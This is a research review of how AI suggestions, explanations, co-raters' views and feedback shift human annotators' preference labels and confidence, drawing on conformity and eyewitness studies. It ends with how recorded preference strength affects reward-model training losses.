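The experiments with fact-checkers, law students and difficult questions all gave participants help while they made their first judgment, so none of them tested how help affects a rater who has already chosen a label. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which requiring a first answer reduced over-reliance, so the results may not apply to raters who receive help after labeling.

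*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets on AI advice, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. When people's own answer conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right, and 20% of the time if the AI was wrong and their own answer had been correct.

People in these datasets usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed with them. They responded somewhat to the quality of the advice, switching 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. That difference is modest, and most of the benefit came from the AI being right more often than wrong. Out of every 100 decisions, the person and the AI disagreed on about 33, with the AI right in 21 and wrong in 13 after rounding. That implies about seven switches to a right answer and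 between two and three to a wrong one. These counts include any changes people would have made without advice, so they probably overstate the AI's effect.

Only 20% moved to a wrong answer here, while 61% adopted a suggestion when GPT-5-mini was wrong. However, the 61% includes people who would have chosen the same wrong answer alone, and it comes from far harder questions. The difference therefore doesn't show that giving a first answer protects people.

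In the ten datasets behind these figures, Berger and colleagues studied advice that gave an answer or a probability with no argument. Adding an argument seems to make people switch more. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied cases where the AI's suggestion contradicted a person's first choice. Compared with a suggestion alone, people were 6.5 times as likely to switch when a written account explained which features had mattered, and 4.9 times as likely when a bar chart showed this. The other types of explanation had no significant effect. People also spent the most time on the text and the bar charts, which fits the idea that people have to engage with an explanation before it can persuade them.

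In the same experiment, people who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to switch, perhaps because they had stronger reasons for it. Written explanations also had much less effect on people who knew about AI. A sevenfold rise in switching would be welcome if the AI were nearly always right and people could tell when it was wrong. The dermatologists in Berger's datasets give some reason for doubt, because they diagnosed skin cancer no better when the AI explained its advice than when it did not.

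The closest experiment to one on revised preference labels is in *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), where 124 people labeled news articles as left-wing, centrist or right-wing and stated their confidence. These labels, like preference labels, depend partly on how the reader interprets tone and emphasis. Participants then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and answered again. The odds of changing the label were about three times higher after a detailed explanation than after a brief one. Confidence also rose, whether or not the AI's label was reliable.

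It is hard to say whether those revisions were legitimate. A detailed explanation might point out loaded words that a reader had missed, which is relevant evidence, but it might also seem more authoritative because it is longer. Wang and colleagues compared the AI's labels with the political leaning of each article's publisher, but a left-wing newspaper can print a neutral article, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the AI or the reader was wrong. Researchers could separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of length by showing some people an equally long but false explanation, as in the pancake example.

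### Effects on later, unaided judgments

A rater who reads hundreds of justifications might also start to judge as the model does, even on items that come with no advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024) report evidence for such an effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, based on experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI changed how people made their own judgments and strengthened their biases more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to AI systems exaggerating the biases they pick up and partly to how people regard AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

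These experiments did not involve preference labels, but the same process could occur in labelling. Suppose raters slightly favour long responses, and a developer trains a model on their labels. The model might learn a stronger bias towards long responses and repeatedly cite thoroughness as a strength in its justifications. Raters who read these justifications could come to prefer length more, and the developer would then train the next model on their new labels. Hiding the justification on later items would not reverse the change in raters' preferences, and comparing their early and late labels would show that the labels had shifted but not why.

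Exposure could also teach raters something useful. The fact-checkers who improved between waves had practised the task, but some had also worked with the AI's evidence or reasoning in earlier rounds. Those raters may have learned from the AI which sources to trust or how to split a sentence into claims. To test this, researchers would need to give some raters sound justifications and others biased ones for some weeks, then compare their unaided labels on new items with those of raters who had done the same amount of work alone.

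## How a co-rater's view changes a label

A rater can check a model's justification, but a co-rater's label often comes without reasons. A rater who learns only that a colleague preferred the other response can't tell whether the colleague spotted an error or clicked in haste. Witnesses to a crime face a similar problem when they discuss what they saw and find that their accounts differ. Psychologists use the term "memory conformity" for cases where one witness's report comes to match another's after such a conversation.

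### Why witnesses' accounts converge

Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two members of each pair the same crime filmed from different angles, so each person saw something the other could not. Some pairs then discussed the crime, and everyone took a recall test alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported at least one of two details that only their partner had seen. Adults over 60 were no more susceptible to this than adults under 30.

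The partners described their own video accurately, so participants had good reason to believe them. Most participants probably had no competing memory, because their video had not shown the detail. Two raters who disagree about a pair of responses have usually read the same text, so the 71% figure is a poor guide to how often raters will switch labels.

*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) reviews why people report what someone else saw. Some want to avoid a disagreement. They weigh the awkwardness of contradicting the other person against the consequences of being wrong, and may return to their own version once alone. Others trust the other person's memory more than their own, so they should give the same answer in private. Still others mistake the other person's account for their own memory, the same source confusion that follows misleading questions.

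Timothy McVeigh rented the truck used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing from a shop where three employees were working. One of them confidently recalled a second man, and the other two, who had not mentioned him at first, later described him too. The FBI now believes that McVeigh came alone. The other two employees may have been reluctant to contradict their colleague, may have trusted the colleague's memory, or may have come to "remember" the man themselves.

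### Separating belief from the wish to agree

Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, compared what people say in front of a group with what they type privately. Each of the 21 participants, all women, sat with three people who secretly worked for the researchers. A square appeared on a screen for three seconds, followed by a bar of shades numbered from 0 to 100, and everyone gave the number of the shade they thought matched the square. The participant always answered last, and on the critical trials the other three had announced numbers about 15 points too high or too low.

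Compared with trials on which the group answered accurately, participants moved 1.53 points towards the false numbers when they typed their answers and 4.33 points when they spoke. The false numbers were about 15 points away, so participants moved roughly 10% of that distance in private and 29% in public. Sowden and colleagues attribute the 1.53 points to belief, because the group could not hear a typed answer, and the other 2.80 to the wish not to disagree in public. The sample was too small to establish which influence was stronger. Participants heard the group before giving any answer, so the experiment tested concurrent information.

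Solomon Asch's earlier experiments on judging the length of lines gave a similar result. Sowden and colleagues report that in one experiment, people repeated the group's wrong answer on 43% of trials when they answered aloud and on 12.5% when they answered privately. People with no group to follow made errors on about 1% of trials.

Rewards for accuracy can also help distinguish belief from the wish to agree. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that such rewards made people less likely to follow a mistaken group when the task was easy, but more likely to follow it when the task was hard. People who go along with the group on an easy item are probably trying to avoid conflict, and a reward gives them a reason to stop. When the item is hard, wanting to be right gives them more reason to trust others. If preference labels work the same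 way, a bonus for accuracy would make raters more likely to keep their own labels on clear pairs and to copy a co-rater's on close ones.

Researchers have to ask where a detail came from to detect source confusion. In one experiment that Gabbert and colleagues describe, partners saw slightly different slides, discussed them, and wrote down what they had seen. They then marked any details they had only heard about. Participants correctly traced about half of their errors to the conversation but said they had seen the rest on the slides. Those who traced a detail to their partner had reported it anyway, perhaps because they believed it.

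People can conform without any conversation. In *Blame Conformity*, Thorley (2015) had participants watch a woman buy a stolen camera in a pub and then read a statement by another supposed witness, which in some versions blamed a bystander. A week later, participants answered questions alone. Just over 40% blamed the bystander when the false statement came from a 21-year-old. Fewer than 8% did so in any other group, including those who read the same accusation from an 82-year-old. Each group had only 28 people, but the difference is large. Participants had nobody to offend, so the supposed witness's credibility probably mattered more than the wish to agree. A written note from a reviewer might influence a rater in the same way, and the reviewer's job title might matter as much as the content.

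### When the outputs stay on the screen

Raters can usually reread both responses, so they are less prone to source confusion than witnesses. But a rater who doesn't reread a long response may later "remember" an error that only a colleague mentioned. Rereading also doesn't show raters which response they first chose.

Raters can change a label to avoid disagreement even when they remember the item well. In Asch's task, people gave the wrong answer in front of others even though the right one was obvious. This pressure is probably strongest when raters are on a call with an adjudicator, or when the person who disagrees with them also decides whether they get more work. It should be weaker when they label alone, since the review *Majority rules* notes that people are less likely to conform for social reasons when they answer in private.

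Raters can also believe a colleague while both responses are in view, particularly when the choice is close or requires expertise. This can be reasonable if the colleague knows more, but people rely on poor signs of who knows more. In another experiment in the review by Gabbert and colleagues, researchers told people that their partner had looked at some pictures for twice as long as they had, although both had looked for the same time. These people conformed more than those who believed they had looked longer than their partner.

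Recording a first answer does not prevent conformity. Gabbert and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which the two members of each pair read different versions of a picture story about a crime, only one of which included an accomplice. Participants answered questions and rated their confidence, discussed the story with their partner, and then answered the same questions again. Most pairs agreed about the accomplice by the end, and the person who had been more confident at first tended to persuade the other. Both had been right about the version they read, so the more confident person had not been more accurate.

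Openly disputing a partner's false claim seems to help people avoid adopting it. In *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024) showed the members of 36 pairs slightly different films of an electrician stealing from a house, then had them discuss the films on a video call. On a later test taken alone, people usually got a detail wrong if they had let their partner's false version pass, and right if they had disputed it. The people who objected probably had better memories to begin with, so the result doesn't show that encouraging objections would protect everyone. Still, raters who can point to a line in a response have a better basis for objecting than witnesses do.

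Conformity can temporarily affect ratings as well as memories. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* reports that children who had seen a group's ratings still conformed to them when they rated again a day later. In earlier work by the same researchers, the effect in adults lasted no more than three days. If the same is true of preference labels, a rater who adopts a colleague's choice during a discussion might return to their own view by the following week.

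### When discussion removes errors

Conversation can also correct mistakes. Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018), in *Recounting a Common Experience*, showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second clip of a car chasing a man and a woman, then interviewed everyone three times. The first and third interviews were individual. For the second, they interviewed the members of 25 pairs separately and the other 50 pairs together. They advised half of these 50 pairs to listen to each other and build on what the other said, but the advice did not change how those pairs talked.

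In the second interview, pairs who talked together without advice dropped 30% of the errors they had made in the first, compared with 18% for pairs interviewed separately. Talking together did not noticeably increase the share of errors that were new. But the pairs who talked also left out more of the correct details they had given earlier (21% compared with 11%), so their joint accounts were shorter and only slightly more accurate. Across the first two interviews, about 82% of their details were correct, compared with 80% for the others.

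The improvement did not clearly last. When witnesses gave their third account alone, those who had talked with each other made about as many errors as those who had not. Discussion seems to have improved the joint account more than the witnesses' individual memories.

Discussion did more good here than in the 2003 experiment, partly because both members of each pair had watched the same clip. A partner who objected to a detail had often noticed a real mistake. Gabbert, Memon and Allan had arranged for partners to supply details missing from the other person's video. Raters are closer to Vredeveldt and van Koppen's witnesses, because both raters read the same two responses. However, a rater usually has to choose a response, while a witness can leave out a doubtful detail. Discussion might therefore do more to remove false claims from written justifications than to correct the labels.

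### Revising one's own answer and a peer's

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) studied how annotators revise answers. In the first pass, paid annotators answered each item without help. In the second, annotators saw an item with an earlier answer and its explanation, and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was their own under self-revision, and came from another, randomly assigned annotator under peer revision. They received no other new information.

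The researchers used three tasks. Annotators read 908 film reviews and guessed the rating out of ten that accompanied each one. For each of 709 mathematics questions, they were given an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and chose which of four explanations best accounted for it. They also answered 250 questions about the order and timing of events. Each task had about 10 to 15 annotators, and four or five usually answered each item in the first pass.

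| Measure | Film ratings | Mathematics | Order and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator, first pass | 2.431 | 0.830 | 0.382 |
| Average annotator, second pass | 1.997 | 0.880 | 0.400 |
| Majority vote, first pass | 1.750 | 0.903 | 0.448 |
| Majority vote, second pass | 1.510 | 0.976 | 0.580 |
| Agreement (α), first pass | 0.819 | 0.685 | 0.529 |
| Agreement (α), second pass | 0.892 | 0.731 | 0.560 |

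The first four rows give the mean squared error for film ratings, where lower is better, and the share of correct answers for the other tasks. Krippendorff's alpha (α), like Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. The average annotator's typical error on film ratings fell from about 1.56 points to 1.41. People improved on all three tasks, but none of the five AI models in the main comparison improved consistently.

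The effect of a peer's answer is harder to determine. Tao and colleagues do not report these averages separately for self-revision and peer revision. Their appendix plots helpful and harmful changes for each setting but does not give the numbers. They report that people changed a peer's answer more often than their own, and that the results of human revision were fairly stable across the two settings. People would change peers' answers more often even if they ignored those answers and relied on their own views, because their views would sometimes differ from their peers'.

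In peer revision, the first and second answers come from different people. If the second answer is better, the reviser did better than the peer, but seeing the peer's answer may not have improved the reviser's judgment. To measure that effect, researchers would need to collect the reviser's own answer before showing them the peer's.

Practice or a second look might explain some of the gain. Tao and colleagues had the AI models answer again without seeing their first answers, but they did not run this control with people. In Markiewicz and colleagues' study of social influence, annotators changed many labels with no peer involved. The groups that changed fewer labels tended to show more signs of improving quality, so frequent revision does not necessarily mean progress.

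The second-pass prompt may have limited copying, because it included instructions to judge independently and not copy the earlier explanation, and a statement that annotators did not have to agree. It also described the earlier answer as another annotator's, so people revising their own work may not have known it was theirs. An adjudicator who asks two raters to settle on one label gives them nearly the opposite instruction.

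Tao and colleagues could tell whether a revision was an improvement because every item had a reference answer. Without reference answers, they would have seen only that annotators changed some answers and agreed more afterwards. A preference between two poems, for example, may have no reference answer.

### Why agreement after exposure is weak evidence of quality

Raters agree more when they have all noticed the same error, but also when they have all followed the same colleague. Suppose five raters judge a pair in which one response really is better, and each has a 70% chance of choosing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three are right is:

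10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If the other four raters copy the first, the majority is right only when the first rater is, which is 70% of the time. The table also shows two cases in between.

| Raters who copy the first | Average agreement between two raters | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83.7% |
| One | 62% | 78.4% |
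| Two | 71% | 70% |
| Four | 100% | 70% |

When raters copy the first rater's label, agreement rises and accuracy falls. In a vote of five, two copied labels are enough to remove the whole benefit of voting, because they form a majority with the first rater's label. The other two raters may still disagree, so the labels can look independent.

A related formula gives the effective number of raters, meaning how many independent raters would be as informative as the group:

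effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. The formula comes from the error variance of an average score. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average of n independent scores has an error variance of σ²/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because correlated errors cancel out less. With five raters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of raters is 5/3, or about 1.67. With 100 raters and the same correlation, it is only 1.98, and adding more raters could never raise it above 2.

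The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable and that someone averages their scores, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. Using it also requires knowing the correlation between raters' errors, which researchers can't measure without the right answers. Errors can be correlated even if raters never meet. For example, five raters who all favour long responses might agree for that reason alone. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) explains that majority voting handles random mistakes well but can amplify a bias that workers share.

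Seeing a colleague's label can still be worthwhile if it improves individual judgments enough to make up for the lost independence. In the example of five raters, a discussion that always ended in unanimity would have to reach the right answer more than 83.7% of the time to beat an independent vote. That can be hard to achieve. On all three tasks that Tao and colleagues studied, a majority vote on the first answers was more accurate than the average annotator's revised answer. In mathematics, the vote was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the average reviser.

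A vote on the revised answers did better still, so revision and voting can work together. But part of that improvement may have come from the second pass having about twice as many answers per item, since the researchers collected both self-revisions and peer revisions. The rise in α on film ratings, from 0.819 to 0.892, is also harder to interpret, because an annotator and a peer who revise the same first answer may agree because they started from it. Error also fell, which is better evidence that the ratings improved.

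### Adjudication and minority views

Annotation projects often settle disagreements through deliberation, in which the raters discuss an item, or adjudication, in which someone else decides. Deliberation can help when raters have understood the task differently. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes real-time discussions of the exact point in dispute, but notes that their success depends on the participants and the task. A short conversation may be enough if one rater missed an error, but if the raters disagree about how funny a poem should be, any agreement they reach may only reflect which of them gave way first.

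Adjudicators can disagree too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of error labels for medical text, notes that projects usually adjudicate an item once and treat the result as final. To test this assumption, the researchers gave some items to two adjudicators. They also found that the original annotators were far more likely to agree that a section had no error than that it had one, as expected when errors are rare. Two annotators who each marked a random 95% of sections as error-free would agree about 90% of the time by chance. Measures such as α correct for chance agreement, but not for agreement that results from one annotator copying another.

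An adjudicated label also reflects the adjudicator's point of view. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that models trained on such labels learn the adjudicator's perspective, even when the guidelines ask for neutrality. In Coyne's terms, this may be acceptable when labels extend the designers' judgment, but not when they serve as evidence about a community's preferences, because one person's view replaces the views of several.

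Some disagreement would remain however carefully raters worked. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar result for posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. Annotators highlighted the words behind their choice, and those who chose different labels highlighted words that overlapped about as much as those who chose the same label (0.586 and 0.568, where 1 means identical words). Those who disagreed seem to have noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

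Three models in that study matched the majority label on about 70% of the disputed posts. That is only slightly more than the 67% expected from a model that copied one annotator at random, if two of three annotators form the majority. Even so, a model that gives each post one label cannot represent both views.

Majority voting can make a minority look smaller than it is. Suppose 30% of users prefer response B as a matter of taste, and five randomly chosen users vote on each of many similar pairs. B will win the majority vote on 16.3% of the pairs. The calculation is the same as for the raters who were right 70% of the time, except that the 30% here are real preferences rather than mistakes. The outvoted users may include the people with the most relevant experience. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, who can see remarks about ageing differently from the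 mostly younger people on crowdwork platforms.

Project managers have an incentive to remove disagreement even when it is real. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that common agreement measures reward projects for excluding annotators or labels that differ from the rest. It describes "jury learning" as one alternative, in which developers choose the make-up of a simulated panel and see how different groups would judge the same content.

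These studies are mostly about how projects combine labels, so they do not show how often raters in the minority change their labels after discussion. Discussion could make disagreement harder to recover than voting does. After a vote, a developer can still recover the minority's labels if the project kept them, which is why *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* recommends releasing every annotator's label alongside the combined ones. But if the minority changed their labels to match the group, the individual labels will show agreement too, unless the project saved the ones raters gave before they conferred.

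## How later information inflates confidence

A rater who learns that a colleague agrees has no reason to change the label, but may become more confident in it. This confidence is inflated if the rater is no more likely to be right than before. In a 1994 experiment by Luus and Wells, pairs of people saw a staged theft and then separately tried to pick out the thief from a set of photographs. The thief's photograph was not in the set, so every choice was wrong. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, report that people who heard that their partner had picked the same photograph were more confident than people who heard nothing about their partner's choice.

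### Feedback after a lineup

Police officers can have the same effect by telling witnesses that they picked the suspect. Wells and Bradfield tested this in 1998. They showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a shop and asked them to find him among five photographs, none of which showed him. The experimenter told some of them, "Good. You identified the actual suspect," and told others nothing. Shortly afterward, all of them answered questions about the identification, including how certain they had been when they made it. Those who had received the feedback recalled being more certain, having a better view of the gunman, and paying closer attention to his face.

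Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined the results of such experiments, which had about 7,000 participants in total, in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014). Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, gives their figures for witnesses who had picked the wrong person. Of these witnesses, 29% of those who received confirming feedback reported confidence of 80% or more, compared with 6% of those who received no feedback.

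Slides in the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* give effect sizes for individual questions. Each effect size is the difference between the average answers with and without feedback, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The slides cover both the 2014 meta-analysis and one from 2006, without identifying which one the figures come from.

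| What witnesses reported | Effect of confirming feedback (d) |
|---|---|
| Certainty about the identification | 0.98 |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 |
| Having a good basis for the identification | 0.90 |
| Ease of the identification | 0.86 |
| Quality of their view | 0.58 |
| Attention they had paid | 0.48 |

The increase of 0.98 standard deviations in certainty is consistent with the percentages that Smalarz gives. If confidence follows a bell curve and 6% of people are above a certain level, raising everyone's confidence by that much would put about 28% above it.

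Witnesses are poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. In a follow-up by Wells and Bradfield, 90% of the witnesses who had received feedback could report what the experimenter had told them. But depending on the question, 52% to 90% denied that the feedback had affected their answer, and those who denied it were no less affected than the rest. Asking raters whether a reviewer's comment influenced them may therefore reveal little about whether it did.

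### Present and remembered confidence

Feedback can change both how sure people are and how sure they remember having been, and one can change without the other. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) cites Brandon Garrett's study of the trials of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. At trial, the eyewitnesses were certain of their mistaken identifications, but in 92 of 161 transcripts (57%) they reported that they had not been certain when they first made them.

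Wells and Bradfield asked witnesses how certain they had been at the time of the identification, so even true feedback should not have changed the answers. Some witnesses may have reported their current certainty instead, but that would not easily explain why they also remembered a better view and closer attention. The experimenters did not record anyone's certainty before giving the feedback, so the comparison with other witnesses shows an average distortion but not which people misremembered.

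Recording certainty first might have changed the result. In a later experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked witnesses to think privately for three minutes about their confidence, view and attention before hearing the feedback, and this largely removed its effect. They concluded that people don't usually store a memory of how confident they are when they make a choice, so when asked later, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness might reason, "I apparently picked the right man, so I must have had a good view."

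*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) tested whether people would form such a memory if they had more time. The researchers showed 253 students a video of a man planting a bomb on a roof and then a lineup without him. Some students received feedback on their choice immediately and others 48 hours later. The researchers expected the delay to weaken the effect of feedback, because students would have had time to think about their choice. But confirming feedback raised the confidence students recalled just as much after the delay. The effect also did not fade when students received feedback at once and answered the questions two days later. Telling students they had picked the wrong man did not clearly lower their recalled confidence.

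If raters are like these witnesses, few will remember how sure they were of a label unless someone asked them at the time. A rater who says a week later, "I was always sure about that one," may be inferring that certainty from a reviewer's approval.

### Why inflated confidence is less informative

Confidence is useful when people who are right tend to be surer than people who are wrong. Confirming feedback shrinks that difference because it raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. In a 2014 study by Smalarz and Wells, people watched videos of witnesses testifying and judged whether each witness had identified the right person. Viewers believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both when the witnesses had received confirming feedback.

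Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination would help viewers tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They questioned 128 witnesses on video and also asked those who had received feedback about its influence. Most of these witnesses admitted that it might have affected some or all of their recollections, but viewers who saw the cross-examination were no better at judging accuracy. Even when viewers know that feedback may have raised a witness's confidence, they can't tell from this how confident the witness would have been without it.

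Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They showed 1,565 people a video of four football fans attacking a man, followed by four lineups of six photographs. Two lineups included an attacker and two did not. After each response, participants read a randomly assigned message saying that most people had given either the same answer or a different one. Below the message, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows how often the rating was above 70%, calculated from the published counts.

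| Participant's response | Told that most people disagreed | Told that most people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the attacker | 39% | 60% |
| Picked the wrong person | 12% | 37% |
| Correctly picked nobody | 18% | 46% |
| Wrongly picked nobody | 15% | 44% |

About 32% of the photographs participants picked showed an attacker, whichever message followed. Among high-confidence picks, the figure was 61% after messages of disagreement but only 43% after messages of agreement. Keeping only the high-confidence answers would therefore have left a higher error rate among participants who received messages of agreement.

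Bell and colleagues used feedback mainly to validate a statistical model that estimates how often people recognise the right answer and how often they guess. Participants had already answered when they saw the message, so it could change only their confidence, and the model correctly attributed its effect to confidence alone. The model also showed that the message affected confidence most when participants had guessed. When they had recognised that an attacker was present or absent, high confidence was 72% as likely after a message of disagreement as after one of agreement. When they had guessed at a face, it was 24% as likely.

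The experiment had no group without feedback, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. It also measured participants' present confidence, and they had no reason to suspect that the messages were random. Learning that most people agree with you is some evidence that you are right, so each participant may have reacted sensibly to a false message. The results suggest that telling raters their preference labels match the majority would raise their confidence most on close calls.

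### Repetition without feedback

Repeating an answer did little to raise people's confidence in two experiments by Lin and colleagues. The 1,474 participants watched a man steal a laptop, then saw the same lineup twice, one to five days apart, without being told whether they were right. Among those who picked the same person both times, average confidence went from 56.0% to 57.3% in one experiment and from 54.5% to 53.0% in the other. People who rejected the lineup both times became about nine points less confident, perhaps because all the faces had become familiar.

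Other studies have found that repetition can raise confidence. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1996 experiment by Shaw and McClure, who interrupted a class and then questioned the students about it several times. The students ended up more confident in their answers to repeated questions than to new ones, but no more accurate. The number of repetitions may matter, since Lin's participants saw only two lineups, and the kind of question may matter too.

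Preparing to defend an answer can also raise confidence. In a 1981 experiment, Wells and colleagues warned some witnesses that a lawyer would try to discredit them, and told them to rehearse their answers. Mistaken witnesses who were warned and told to rehearse were more confident under questioning than mistaken witnesses who were not. Writing a justification for a preference label also means building a case for a choice, so it might make raters more confident without any new information. In Markiewicz's study of social influence, annotators' average certainty rose during the project with no feedback on particular labels. Researchers therefore need to subtract ordinary drift from changes in confidence as well as from changes in labels.

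### AI suggestions and annotators' confidence

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied the confidence of annotators who saw an AI model's suggestions. The 410 annotators read excerpts from recorded community conversations and ticked the themes each speaker had mentioned, making more than 7,000 annotations in total. Two hundred excerpts came from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination and had 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". The other 200 came from Boston and had 41 possible labels, on subjects such as housing and street violence.

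Some annotators worked without suggestions. For the New York excerpts, others saw GPT-4's suggested labels in one of three displays: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or the usual answer options with the suggested ones already highlighted. The researchers also tested the first list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and with the Boston excerpts. Each annotator saw only one version, and five annotators labelled each excerpt in each version.

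The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Part of the increase may be due to an extra question about whether the suggestions helped.

After finishing, annotators rated their overall confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. For the New York excerpts, every group with suggestions was significantly more confident than the group without them. Schroeder and colleagues describe the effects as small to medium. The Boston result is unclear because the researchers list task confidence among the ratings that rose but report in the same sentence that "confidence in the task itself" did not. One of the two phrases may refer to a separate question about how well annotators understood the task.

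Annotators followed GPT-4's suggestions closely. A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested for the New York excerpts when they couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the display, when they could. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without seeing the suggestions and 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels.

A majority of annotators marked four conversation excerpts as mentioning a decision based on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they had the plain list of suggestions. A health department relying on the assisted labels would have thought that evidence played a much larger part in people's vaccination decisions.

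Showing annotators the model's suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4's labels against the annotators' majority labels using the F1 score, which penalises both extra and missing labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. Neither model's labels had changed, so the scores rose because the annotators' labels had moved towards the models' labels.

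These results suggest confidence inflation but do not prove it. The themes had no independently established right answers, so the annotators with suggestions may have been more accurate as well as more confident. GPT-4's suggestions could have included themes that tired or inexperienced readers had missed. The higher agreement among assisted annotators doesn't show whether they were more accurate, since they had all seen the same suggestions.

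Schroeder and colleagues checked accuracy only with two test questions hidden among each annotator's excerpts. Annotators failed 11.6% of these questions, with no significant difference between those who had suggestions and those who did not. Greater confidence without better performance would be consistent with inflation, but the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the test could not show whether suggestions improved judgment on harder excerpts.

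Another problem is that the suggestions appeared together with each excerpt, so there was no first label or earlier confidence rating to compare with the final one. Annotators rated their confidence only once, for the whole task, so the rating does not show whether they were surer of the labels they copied or of those they chose themselves. The experiment on the political leaning of news articles did measure confidence before and after the AI's label appeared, but it also lacked a good independent standard for the right answer.

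To demonstrate inflation, researchers would need to use items with known answers, record a label and a confidence rating for each, show raters the suggestion, and then ask for both again. A rise in confidence from 60% to 80% would be inflation if accuracy stayed at 60%, but it would be justified if accuracy also rose to 80%.

### From confidence to preference strength

Confidence could affect a reward model if surer raters record stronger preferences. Confidence differs from strength of preference, since a rater can be certain that one poem is only slightly better than another. But a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" has no separate place to record doubt, so some raters may choose "slightly better" when they are unsure, even if they suspect the difference is large.

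In the HelpSteer2 data, the strength of a preference seems to largely reflect the difference in quality between the two responses. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the recorded preference and the difference in the responses' helpfulness scores. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that strength is also related to how settled a preference is. No study described here has tested whether raising raters' confidence makes them record stronger preferences, so this is still an assumption.

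If it does happen, the consequences depend on how the developer uses strength. Wang and colleagues tested a loss that Touvron and colleagues had introduced in 2023 for Meta's Llama 2. It subtracts a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)

Here A is the response the rater preferred. Wang and colleagues set the margin m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With a larger margin, the reward model must separate the scores further to reach the same loss.

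The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with the gap, and therefore how hard training pushes the scores apart. Its size for this loss is σ(m − gap). If the reward model scores A one point above B, the size is σ(0) = 0.50 when m = 1 and σ(2) = 0.88 when m = 3. The table compares these sizes with those for the ordinary loss and for Wang and colleagues' own version, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the recorded strength.

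| Loss | Gradient for "slightly better" | Gradient for "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| With a margin | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Multiplied by strength | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The rater prefers A in every case, so a move from "slightly better" to "much better" has no effect under the ordinary loss. The same move makes the push toward A about 1.8 times as strong if the loss includes a margin, and three times as strong if the loss is multiplied by the strength of the preference.

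The margin matters more when the reward model already scores the rater's preferred response higher. If A's score is five points higher than B's, the gradient is 0.02 with m = 1 and 0.12 with m = 3. If A's score is three points lower, both gradients are close to 1. Inflated strength would therefore do little to correct a reward model's mistakes, but would keep pushing apart scores already in the right order.

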